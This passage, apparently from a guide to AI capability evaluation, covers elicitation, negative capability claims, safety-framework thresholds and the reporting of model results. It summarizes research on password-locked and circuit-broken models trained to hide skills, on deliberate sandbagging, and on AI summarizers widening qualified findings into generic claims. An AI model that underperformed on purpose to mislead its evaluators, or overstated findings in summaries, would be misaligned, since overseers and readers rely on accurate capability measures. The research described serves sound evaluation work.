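The results of Yue and colleagues show that training can make a model lose solutions it used to find occasionally, but not that the original model's pass@k is an upper limit on what training can achieve. Milletarì and Kundu state explicitly that it is not. No number of failed attempts can prove that an ability was completely absent before training. For each of the 31 picture requests, 32 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 9%. But whether researchers call the change a new ability or a more reliable old one, a user who gets one picture per request would see the success rate rise from 9% or less to 93%.

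## Elicitation and the claim that a model cannot do something

The image model in the last example failed every attempt before further training and usually succeeded afterward, so the early failures did not mean that such pictures were far beyond it. To show that a model can do a task, a tester needs only one confirmed success under one set of conditions. Failures show that the model can't do the task only if the attempts would probably have succeeded had it been able to.

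Suppose a tester thinks there is a probability q that a model has a certain skill, and a chance d that the test would bring out the skill if the model had it. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the skill is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

If q, the probability before the test that the model has the skill, is 50%, and the test brings out an existing skill 95% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If the test brings out the skill only 40% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 37.5%.

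Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. It includes better prompts, tools, more attempts and further training. A claim that a model can't do something is therefore only as good as the elicitation behind it. The claim also depends on what we mean by a skill that a model has but doesn't show.

### What a model would do if it "tried"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old philosophical account of human ability to propose that a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, to explain why a success rate alone isn't enough. In poor light, Kevin may make many mistakes even though he knows how to tell real vases from fake ones. He may also get every vase right without knowing how, because he has memorized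 these particular vases, or because he picks out the worn ones and the forgeries happen to be worn.

A model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across tasks of the relevant kind when its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

The phrase "directed at doing X" lets the definition apply to a system without intentions. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester alters something in the prompt that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't.

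Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt began with an instruction to always answer 57, the answer would stay the same after the numbers changed, and the correct answer to the original question would be no evidence that the model can add.

Under the success principle, the user who sent the prompt is the one who tried. To judge the model's skill, however, the model's own output has to count as an attempt. Refusals and programs that solve a different problem from the one in the prompt are therefore not evidence about skill.

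### What belongs to the model

Harding and Sharadin define a language model as its parameters and architecture, which together turn a list of tokens into a score for every possible next token. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the prompt, the temperature, the content filters and the software that splits text into tokens. They regard this boundary as a convention. Software that stayed the same in every evaluation could sensibly count as part of the model. An elaborate harness may amount to a new model.

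A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce the blocked material, but the product as a whole can't deliver it. The same distinction applies to the invented model and the harness that cut off 200 of its runs.

On this account, testers and developers can change a success rate by changing how often the model attempts the intended task or how often its attempts succeed. Worked examples in a prompt can make the model more likely to attempt the task. Asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it attempt them less often, and leaves the skill in place.

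Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and collect many tasks that call for it.
2. Run the tasks under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that are not attempts at X, using a test chosen in advance.
4. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under any one set of conditions, conclude that it is able to do X. Otherwise, conclude that it is not.

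For a fair comparison between two models, the procedure uses the conditions in which each model does best, even if that means different prompts. Identical prompts can be unfair in the way that identical lighting would be unfair to a person with poor night vision. A tester can't rig the comparison by putting the answer in the prompt, because a model that merely repeats the answer isn't attempting the task. (As with choosing the best wording, the tester should confirm the chosen conditions on new runs.)

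### Objections to the account

Strictly speaking, the procedure can show that a model has an ability but cannot establish the negative verdict in the last step. By definition, a model lacks an ability only if no suitable background conditions exist, and a tester can try only some conditions. Harding and Sharadin also allow a narrower question about what a model can do in a particular product. If customers can change only the prompt, the tester has far fewer conditions to cover, and a negative answer is easier to defend.

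They discuss another objection themselves. Suppose training worked so well that a model never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability. They reply that the account could also require a practically available first step, meaning an action that the model has a reasonable probability of taking and that would lead to success. This handles the case, but it brings back the question of how high the probability must be.

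The test for trying may not work for translation, because almost any change to the text matters to the task and there may be no irrelevant change to make. The test also can't separate two skills that always produce the same output. Harding and Sharadin accept both limits and suggest that testers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

The test is especially hard to apply to programs. A model rarely writes the same program twice, so "the output stays the same" would have to mean that the programs do the same thing. A weak model's faulty programs may behave differently each time even when all of them are real attempts. If a tester discarded those as non-attempts, most of the remaining runs would be successes. On a task with 3 successes in 20 runs, discarding 15 erratic failures would raise the success rate from 15% to 60%. Harding and Sharadin warn that the verdict becomes less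 reliable as the tester discards more outputs, so a report should give the number discarded and the success rate across all runs.

### Elicitation step by step

Elicitation usually begins with easy changes to the prompt and ends with changes to the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers most of the steps below, but not fine-tuning.

| Step | What the tester does | Failures it may remove |
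|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | States the goal clearly, or asks for a plan | The model misread the task |
| Worked examples | Puts solved tasks in the prompt | The model attempted the wrong kind of answer |
| Tools | Adds a command line, a programming environment or the internet | The model could not run or check its work |
| More computation | Raises the token limit | The model ran out of room |
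| More attempts | Collects several answers and chooses one, or lets copies of the model criticize each other | An unlucky run |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on solved tasks or on rewards | The skill is there but prompts don't bring it out |

In its checklist, AISI tells staff to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring faults and keep the test tasks out of any material used for elicitation. It also asks them to report methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. According to AISI, research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

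How much a tester can improve a model's performance depends on what the developer has already done. METR (2024) tested agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised their performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's work on prompts and tools brought smaller gains that could have been due to chance. This is some evidence that good post-training already elicits much of what a model can do, but the models are old and the tasks were short.

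The amount of computation a model can use matters a great deal on longer tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets that were mostly 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. When a run's text grew too long, the harness replaced the earlier parts with a summary written by the model. On the five main benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers per run.

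AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarizes the gains:

- Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a budget of 5 million improved them by about 22%.
- Models solved about 8% of AISI's short computer security tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.
- No model completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens.
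- With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing security tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks of about 14 hours.

Newer models gained more from large computing budgets than older ones did, so tests with a fixed budget can increasingly understate the latest models' abilities. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

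Some of these gains require a checker that users may not have. McFadyen and colleagues ran the five main benchmarks in two ways. In one, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and stopped at the first correct one (on HealthBench it gave a partial score). In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, knowing whether an answer was correct made a large difference. A success with that feedback shows that the model can find the solution when a checker can identify it. This applies to a company with good automated tests, but not to a student with a hard question.

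If a bigger token budget doesn't improve results, the model may have reached its limit, or the harness may be wasting the extra tokens through poor summaries or time limits. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on every benchmark, and they treat their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

### Testing elicitation on models with a hidden skill

To find out how often elicitation works, researchers need models whose skills they already know. They can make such a model by training a capable model to hide a skill. If an elicitation method then fails to recover the skill, the method is at fault.

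In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skills without the password. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the main tasks were programming, maths, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions.

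For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, fine-tuning needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the skill, however many the researchers used. This matters when a model is better than anyone who could demonstrate the task.

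Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. It worked well when the locked model sometimes answered correctly on its own. It worked poorly on maths, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. It didn't work at all when the locked model produced random tokens. Reinforcement learning is therefore least reliable when almost every run fails, which is when a tester most needs it.

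Later results are less encouraging for fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared methods on a base Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions. The researchers hid a skill in each, using either a password or circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen topics. The table gives the accuracy each method recovered.

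| Method | Password, base | Password, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
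| The study's own method, which alters selected internal components | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, five worked examples recovered far more accuracy than fine-tuning did. On the circuit-broken base model, however, fine-tuning recovered more than twice as much as the examples. A tester who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated at least one model. Fine-tuning also gave unstable results, with a standard deviation of 17 points in accuracy across five trials on the password-locked base model. These findings may differ from the 2024 results because of the models, the tasks or the training settings.

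These experiments are the best available way to estimate d, the chance that elicitation would bring out a skill, but they may overestimate it. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the strong models to do well on the tasks, which may have made the hidden skills easier to find than natural ones. When they trained small models with a locked skill from the start, unlocking it took two to four times as much data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that training a model to show a set behaviour can damage its other abilities, so findings about such a model may not apply to ordinary ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that skills may be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms deliberately than from one that researchers trained to hide a skill.

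### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Strong elicitation can lead a tester to overestimate what the original model could do. If the tester fine-tunes a model on enough solved tasks, the model may learn a skill that it didn't have before. Its success is then weak evidence that the original model had the skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it shows it in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

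Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model. They accept the new model's success as indirect evidence about the old one if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. The idea is that so little training can reveal an existing skill but can't create a new one.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested how much a model improves when only a few of its parameters are trained. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters, out of the billions in a model, can hold little new knowledge, so much of the improvement probably came from skills the model already had.

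Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the push in bits of information. The cost of predicting an answer is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. An answer with a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, and one with 25% costs 2 bits. For n training examples, excess description length is

(total loss on the n answers, each predicted before the model trains on it) − n × (average loss on a new answer after training).

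To estimate how much information about the task in general a model has taken from the examples, we add up its bits for every answer and subtract what the total would have been at its final rate. Suppose two models each start at 2 bits per answer and reach 0.1 bits after 100 examples. The first drops to 0.1 bits after one example, so its total is 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves a difference of 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging about 1.05 bits per answer, so its total is about 105 bits and the difference is about 95. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed about 50 times as much information. The first probably had the skill already, while the second had to learn it.

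One example can be enough because it may show the model which task to do. "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and a single worked answer shows which kind the tester wants. In tests on arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning, *Bits That Count* found that eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

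The measure depends on the training method and settings. A model may also learn the required answer format quickly and the skill slowly, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. A simple skill takes little data to teach. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to behave differently when a certain year appears in the prompt. Success after training on a few examples is therefore convincing evidence that the model already had the skill only if the skill is too complicated to learn from so few.

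Another test is whether the improvement transfers to tasks that were not in the training set. Examples about biology can't teach a model law, so if its law answers improve too, it probably knew the law already. Greenblatt and colleagues found such transfer between subjects and between maths and programming, even when different passwords locked the skills. But fine-tuning on a subject that they had never locked did little to unlock the others, so a lack of transfer doesn't prove that a skill is missing. Redwood Research describes a trade-off in choosing training tasks, because tasks close to the test may teach the skill and tasks far from it may fail to bring it out.

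There may be no sharp line between revealing an ability and teaching it, especially when the ability combines others the model already has. Testers don't need to draw one if they report how much training the model needed. If readers know that a model did a task after training on 30 examples, they can judge how easily someone else could get the same result, whether they call the training revealing or teaching. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest using the computation needed for fine-tuning to measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

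### When a tester can stop

No amount of elicitation covers every possible prompt or tool, so testers need a reason to stop. AISI checks how results change as computation increases. If results are still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it finds by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve levels off as the budget grows. Too low a budget leads testers to underestimate the model, while too high a budget wastes money on unproductive tokens, as AISI points out in earlier work on security tests.

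The length of a task gives a rough idea of how many tokens an agent needs to complete it. Across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These figures vary widely between tasks, but if a model fails a task that would take a person a week, and its budget was a million tokens, the failure is still almost no evidence about its skill.

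A flat curve alone is not enough reason to stop, since it can also mean that the harness has reached a limit. The tester should first have tried several methods, because the hidden-skill experiments show that one may fail where another succeeds. It also helps to run the same procedure on a model known to have the skill, because if that model fails too, the procedure is at fault.

Redwood Research bases the decision to stop elicitation on who will use the model. The testers have to be at least as capable as the users they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors could plausibly be more capable than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but not more capable than everyone who might modify a model once its parameters are published. The claim that a model with published parameters can't help with an attack therefore also depends on a forecast of what other people will discover.

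### How failures become a claim about a threshold

AI developers' safety frameworks define levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. To release a model without those safeguards, a developer has to argue that the model is below the relevant level. Redwood Research divides this argument into four steps. The developer specifies the harm, builds a safer substitute task, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and uses the result to estimate an upper bound on the harm in real use.

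The last step is the weak one because a test score is a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve, and the framework requires an upper bound. Developers add a safety margin to account for the difference. METR has proposed margins that allow for improvements after the test, including those made by outsiders who steal the model's parameters.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on OpenAI's protein test, below the warning level of 0.60, so better elicitation would have to raise the score by half to reach that level. This margin would be reassuring if the testers had tried several methods and seen no further improvement, but given gains like those AISI measured, it would look thin if they had used only a basic prompt and a small budget.

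Outsiders usually can't check this for themselves. When METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the company's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading, so the conclusion rests partly on the developer's word. A framework's claim that a model cannot do something should also have an expiry date. If the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers, it can repeat the tests as elicitation methods improve and add safeguards if the results change, but it can't take back parameters it has already published.

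### The thirteen unsolved tasks

The invented model failed all 20 valid runs on each of 13 tasks. As calculated earlier, its success rate on each task could still be as high as 14%, and that limit applies only under the original conditions. Before telling customers that the model can't do these tasks, the team should find out how good its attempts were.

It first checks whether the failed programs were attempts at the right task. For two of the tasks, the model writes much the same program after the team changes the bug report, so it was apparently responding to something else. The team then adds one form of elicitation after another and keeps each in place for the next step. It makes 20 new runs per unsolved task at each step, except where the table gives another number. (These results are also invented.)

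| Step | Tasks solved for the first time | Tasks still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompt and two worked examples | 2 | 11 |
| A tool for running tests | 1 | 10 |
| Ten times the token budget | 3 | 7 |
| 100 runs per task | 1 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning on 30 tasks from other projects | 1 | 5 |

"The model cannot do these 13 tasks" would have been false for at least seven of them. Customers with the original budget should still expect failure on the three that needed more tokens. The model solved the task from the 100 runs only once, which is useful only to a customer with cheap and reliable tests.

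Only the task solved after fine-tuning leaves doubt about what the released model can do. The released model probably had most of the necessary skill, because the 30 training tasks came from other projects and didn't contain the solution, and 30 examples are too few to teach much about repairing software. But customers who can't fine-tune the model won't be able to use that skill.

The released model failed all 100 runs on each of the last five tasks, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 3% per task under the best conditions the team tried. A stronger model solved all five in the same harness, so the tasks are possible and the grader doesn't reject every solution.

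The original runs cost $1.50 each, so a run with ten times the tokens could cost up to $15, and the 700 runs at the fourth step could cost up to $10,500. The team decides that no customer would spend more on seven programming tasks, and stops. It can then write: "The released model completed none of these five tasks in 100 runs each, with worked examples, a test tool and ten times the standard token budget. Fine-tuning on 30 other tasks did not help. We stopped because of cost." If token prices fall by 90%, the reason for stopping no longer holds and the team should test the five tasks again.

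## From test results to claims about a model or about AI

The team's statement about the last five tasks specifies the model, the number of runs, the tools and the token budget. A colleague might shorten it to "the model cannot do these tasks", which leaves out the conditions and goes beyond what 100 failed runs per task can show. A journalist might then turn that into "AI cannot do these tasks", which also leaves out the model and is false, because a stronger model solved all five tasks in the same harness.

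*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a made-up example of how this could happen in medicine. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and conclude in their abstract that "LLMs [large language models] fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, but a doctor who reads the article cannot tell which model failed.

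A category claim is a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" as a class, drawn from tests of particular models. Category claims are easy to support in either direction because there are so many models to choose from. Suppose ten models each solve a task in 15% of runs, and each is run once. If their results are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one succeeds, which somebody could report as "AI solves the task". Likewise, if each model succeeds in 85% of runs, there is an 80% chance that at least one fails, which somebody could report as "AI fails the task".

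### An audit of 18,574 papers

To find out how common such claims are, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They had an AI model read the titles and abstracts of 112,303 records. It identified 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law, education or programming.

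They then measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available. Their main scale was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, the gap is the score of the best model available at the time of testing minus the score of the best model the paper tested.

The median gap was 10.45 points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It grew by about 4 points a year. The models in papers also improved, but more slowly than the best models, which gained about 12.5 points a year.

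The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, and most papers don't give a date. Only 18.4% of the 4,757 full texts that the AI model could check for a date included one. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays:

| Date of testing | Median gap |
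|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be a year earlier | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 |

The first three rows also use stated dates where papers give them. The 3.52 in the last row does not depend on assumed dates, but it may not be typical of other papers. Medical papers, for example, give a date far more often than programming papers (28% compared with 5%). At least a quarter of the 746 papers had no gap. We can therefore conclude that the typical paper tests a model behind the best available, but not that the model is 10 points behind.

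Unclear model names add to the uncertainty. Many authors wrote only "ChatGPT", which has run on several models. The audit counted these cases as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Gringras and Salahshoor guessed the model from the date instead, the median gap fell to 9.01.

The researchers estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make category claims, with a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. The AI model labelled only about 42% of abstracts this way, but a comparison with human labels on a sample showed that it had missed about a quarter of the category claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. If the true share is 53%, these error rates would produce 0.53 × 75% + 0.47 × 5%, or about 42%. The odds that an abstract makes a category claim rose by about 23% a year.

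Some of these claims may be well supported, because the audit counts a conclusion drawn from a dozen leading models the same as one drawn from a single weak model. Readers often can't tell from the abstract which kind of conclusion they are reading, or find out how the researchers used the model. Among papers on models that can reason at length, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts state whether reasoning was on.

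Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a conclusion based on a model far behind the frontier may still be true. They did not repeat any of the experiments, so they don't know which conclusions would change with a newer model. An old model's failure is usually weaker evidence about current models than its success, since newer models tend to be able to do more. A large gap between the tested model and the frontier therefore matters most for negative claims. However, their audit found no sign that the models tested in papers with negative conclusions were further behind the frontier than those in papers with positive ones.

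### Underclaiming

The concern about outdated failures is older than today's models. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) uses "underclaiming" for academic claims that make the best systems sound much less capable than they are.

One of Bowman's cases begins in 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and only 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 89 and 69 on the same two tests. The misleading sentences still lowered its score by 20 points, but it made only about half as many errors on the altered test as the earlier system. A prominent paper from 2020 nevertheless cited the 2017 study as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

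Bowman argues that underclaiming makes it harder to prevent harm. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist it doesn't. The company may then ignore their warnings about bias, even if those warnings are correct. Governments and researchers who underestimate current systems will also be less prepared for more capable ones.

According to Bowman, researchers often play down AI's successes in response to hype. But academics can also understate what AI can do without meaning to counter hype. Careful analysis takes time, and Bowman acknowledges that using an older model makes earlier results easier to reproduce. Gringras and Salahshoor add that publication delays and the cost of access may influence which models researchers test. They also suggest that some authors may write about "AI" because other abstracts do. Neither work measures how much each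 reason contributes. The reasons matter because they call for different remedies. Advice about hype won't help a researcher who needs funding because they can't afford the best model.

### Overclaiming

The opposite mistake is to turn a few selected successes into a claim about what a model, or AI in general, can do. Someone selling the invented model would do this by showing customers only the programs that worked. Developers do the same when they announce solved mathematical problems without saying how many were attempted.

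Bowman's example of overclaiming is a well-known 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation. The system translated news from Chinese into English. Most people would expect a human-level translator to handle far more than that. Bowman cites four later studies to support the view that the claim was severely overstated.

A true claim about the best model can also mislead people who use a weaker one. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, solved an average of 80.8% of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades, including less reasoning, a cheaper model, a simpler harness and no tools, would together reduce this to 9.9%. That figure is only illustrative, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three direct comparisons also involve a change of model. Still, a school that reads "AI can repair software"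 and buys the cheapest product could be badly disappointed.

Overclaiming can do at least as much damage as underclaiming. Bowman warns that it encourages the reckless use of AI where mistakes cause serious harm. A hospital may put patients at risk if it relies on a few impressive diagnoses, and it may miss a useful tool if it judges AI by an old model's failures. Both errors can occur in the same literature review. Bowman points out that such a review will tend to set the successes of the latest systems beside the failures of earlier ones, because studies of a system's weaknesses usually appear well after the system does.

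### What readers infer from a general claim

Philosophers disagree about what makes generic claims true, but psychologists can measure how people interpret them. In 2010 Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman told participants about invented animals. Some participants read a claim such as "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Others read that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches have purple feathers, and judged whether the generic claim was true.

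*Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, summarizes the results. People who read the generic claim inferred that about 96% of the animals had the feature, but the average percentage at which people accepted the claim was only about 69%. Some accepted it even at 10%. When the claim began with "most", the two averages were nearly equal, at 78% and 77%. The researchers concluded that people accept generic claims on little evidence and then infer that the feature is very common.

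*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison in four preregistered studies with 665 participants. It again found a large difference, for claims about groups of people as well as animals. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) had already found the same pattern in children.

Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, object to how the original study measured acceptance. The study averaged all the percentages at which a person called the claim true, which does not give the lowest percentage the person would accept. For example, someone who thinks "most" means more than half would accept both 70% and 90%, which average 80%, but their minimum is just over 50%.

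Reuter and colleagues therefore asked participants directly for the minimum percentage that would make each claim true. For "most", "some", "usually" and "typically", participants inferred about 10 percentage points more than this minimum. For generic claims, the difference was statistically significant for dangerous features such as "deadly red feathers", but not for ordinary ones. The gap between acceptance and inference is therefore not unique to generic claims, and people probably need more evidence to accept generic claims than the original study suggested.

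The new experiments still support the finding that matters most to evaluators, that people infer a high percentage from a generic claim. Participants inferred a substantially higher percentage from "lorches have red feathers" than from the same claim with "usually" or "most". A customer who reads "this model writes working programs" may likewise expect it to succeed nearly every time, when the real rate is 15%. The effect could be weaker for software, because people know that programs often fail and, according to one theory that Cella and colleagues discuss, readers adjust their estimates to what they already know.

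Speakers can exploit these inferences. Neufeld and colleagues describe experiments in which speakers who shared a goal with their listeners chose wording that would convey roughly the right percentage. When their goals conflicted, speakers chose misleading wording if it helped them. A seller can mislead buyers in the same way with "this model writes working programs", even if the sentence is true in some sense.

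### Generic wording in scientific papers

Scientists often make generic claims. In 2019 Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues found at least one such claim in the title, highlights or abstract of 89% of 1,149 psychology articles. Some are harmless, but others extend a result far beyond the people studied.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers interpret such claims. It used 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, each written in three ways: as a generic claim ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense ("statins reduced the risk"), and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The participants, 192 people without a graduate degree and 240 with one, rated how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales.

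Generic claims seemed broader than past-tense claims by 0.36 points and broader than hedged claims by 0.30. Past-tense claims were slightly more credible than generic ones, by 0.05 points, while hedging lowered credibility by 0.14. These effects are small, but they suggest that authors lose little by using the past tense to report what happened.

Psychologists interpreted generic claims more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers did so by 0.48 points. A researcher may therefore write "language models fail at diagnosis" with the study's limits in mind, while a member of the public may take it to apply to language models generally.

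AI systems can widen a claim further when people use them to summarize research. Peters and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both rated generic claims as broader and more credible than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium effect, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose a plain generic claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim in 52% of its responses, but DeepSeek mostly preferred "this study suggests".

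*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared scientific texts with summaries by ten AI models to check whether the summaries kept quantities and the past tense. Peters and colleagues report that the models often replaced qualified claims with generic ones. A summary could, for example, turn a careful statement like "the model diagnosed 12 of 40 cases" into "the model struggles with diagnosis".

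These experiments used conclusions from psychology and medicine. For papers about AI, the best evidence is the audit's figure of 52.5%, which covers only category claims. "GPT-4o mini fails at diagnosis" is also a generic claim, but the audit would not count it because it names a specific model. The share of AI abstracts with some kind of generic claim could therefore be higher.

### What reporting standards require

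A reporting standard lists the details a paper must include. Several already cover medical AI. CONSORT-AI is for clinical trials, STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD-LLM for clinical prediction models. MI-CLEAR-LLM covers medical studies of language models more broadly. Outside medicine, REFORMS covers science that uses machine learning, and Sebastian Baltes and colleagues wrote guidelines in 2025 for software engineering research that uses language models.

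Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these fully fits the most common type of study, in which researchers try an existing model on a practical task. They propose a 13-item standard, VERSIO-AI. The table compares it with four of the others, based on their descriptions.

| Standard | What authors have to report |
|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | Exact model version, access method, test dates, choice of model tier, comparison group, reasoning settings, tools, harness, prompting, sampling settings, runs per item, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence |
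| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Items include model version, training cutoff, web access, query date, exact prompts and how the study handled randomness |
| Baltes and colleagues | Use of language models, versions and settings, tool design, prompts and logs, human checks, baselines, metrics and limitations |
| TRIPOD-LLM | 19 main items, including how the developers built and validated the model and what it is for |
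| REFORMS | 32 general items for research based on machine learning |

For the doctor in the earlier example, the most useful items are the model version, test date and settings. VERSIO-AI and MI-CLEAR-LLM both include the version and date, but VERSIO-AI covers more of the settings. It also has an item on whether the conclusion matches the evidence, which most directly addresses category claims.

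A checklist helps only if authors follow it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review that checked 159 papers in leading medical journals against the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 50.9% gave the query date, 49.1% the exact prompts and 15.1% the details about randomness. Journals could enforce a few items by rejecting papers that omit them. Gringras and Salahshoor propose this for the exact model version, the reasoning setting and a statement of scope, which tells readers whether the paper is about the best models available, models in ordinary use or one tier of model. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences.

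VERSIO-AI is still a draft. Its separate specification has a different rule, under which journals would reject papers that omit the model version or the test date. The test date belongs on the short list, because without it readers can't tell how outdated a result is. Neither list includes the item on matching conclusions to evidence, so a paper could pass and still conclude that "AI fails at diagnosis".

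The full checklist also has no separate item for broken runs, grading errors or how researchers chose their tasks. A team with results like those in the invented batch should report all three.

### Three sentences for the invented batch

The invented team's report would begin with the exact model version, the harness, the settings and the test dates. It could then summarize the results in three sentences, all in the past tense.

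A report can state the usual result like this: "The released model completed 15% of 400 valid runs on 20 programming tasks, and all its successes came from seven of the tasks. Our harness cut off another 200 runs. If we count those as failures, the success rate is 10%."

A customer can conclude that the model fails most single attempts at tasks like these. If the team drew the tasks at random from customers' requests, 15% is also the best estimate of the model's success rate on new requests, though the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 28%. The rate on any one task may be far from 15%, because the results varied widely between tasks.

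A claim about what is possible could read, "The released model completed 14 of the 20 tasks at least once, with up to 100 runs per task and, where needed, worked examples, a test tool and ten times the token budget."

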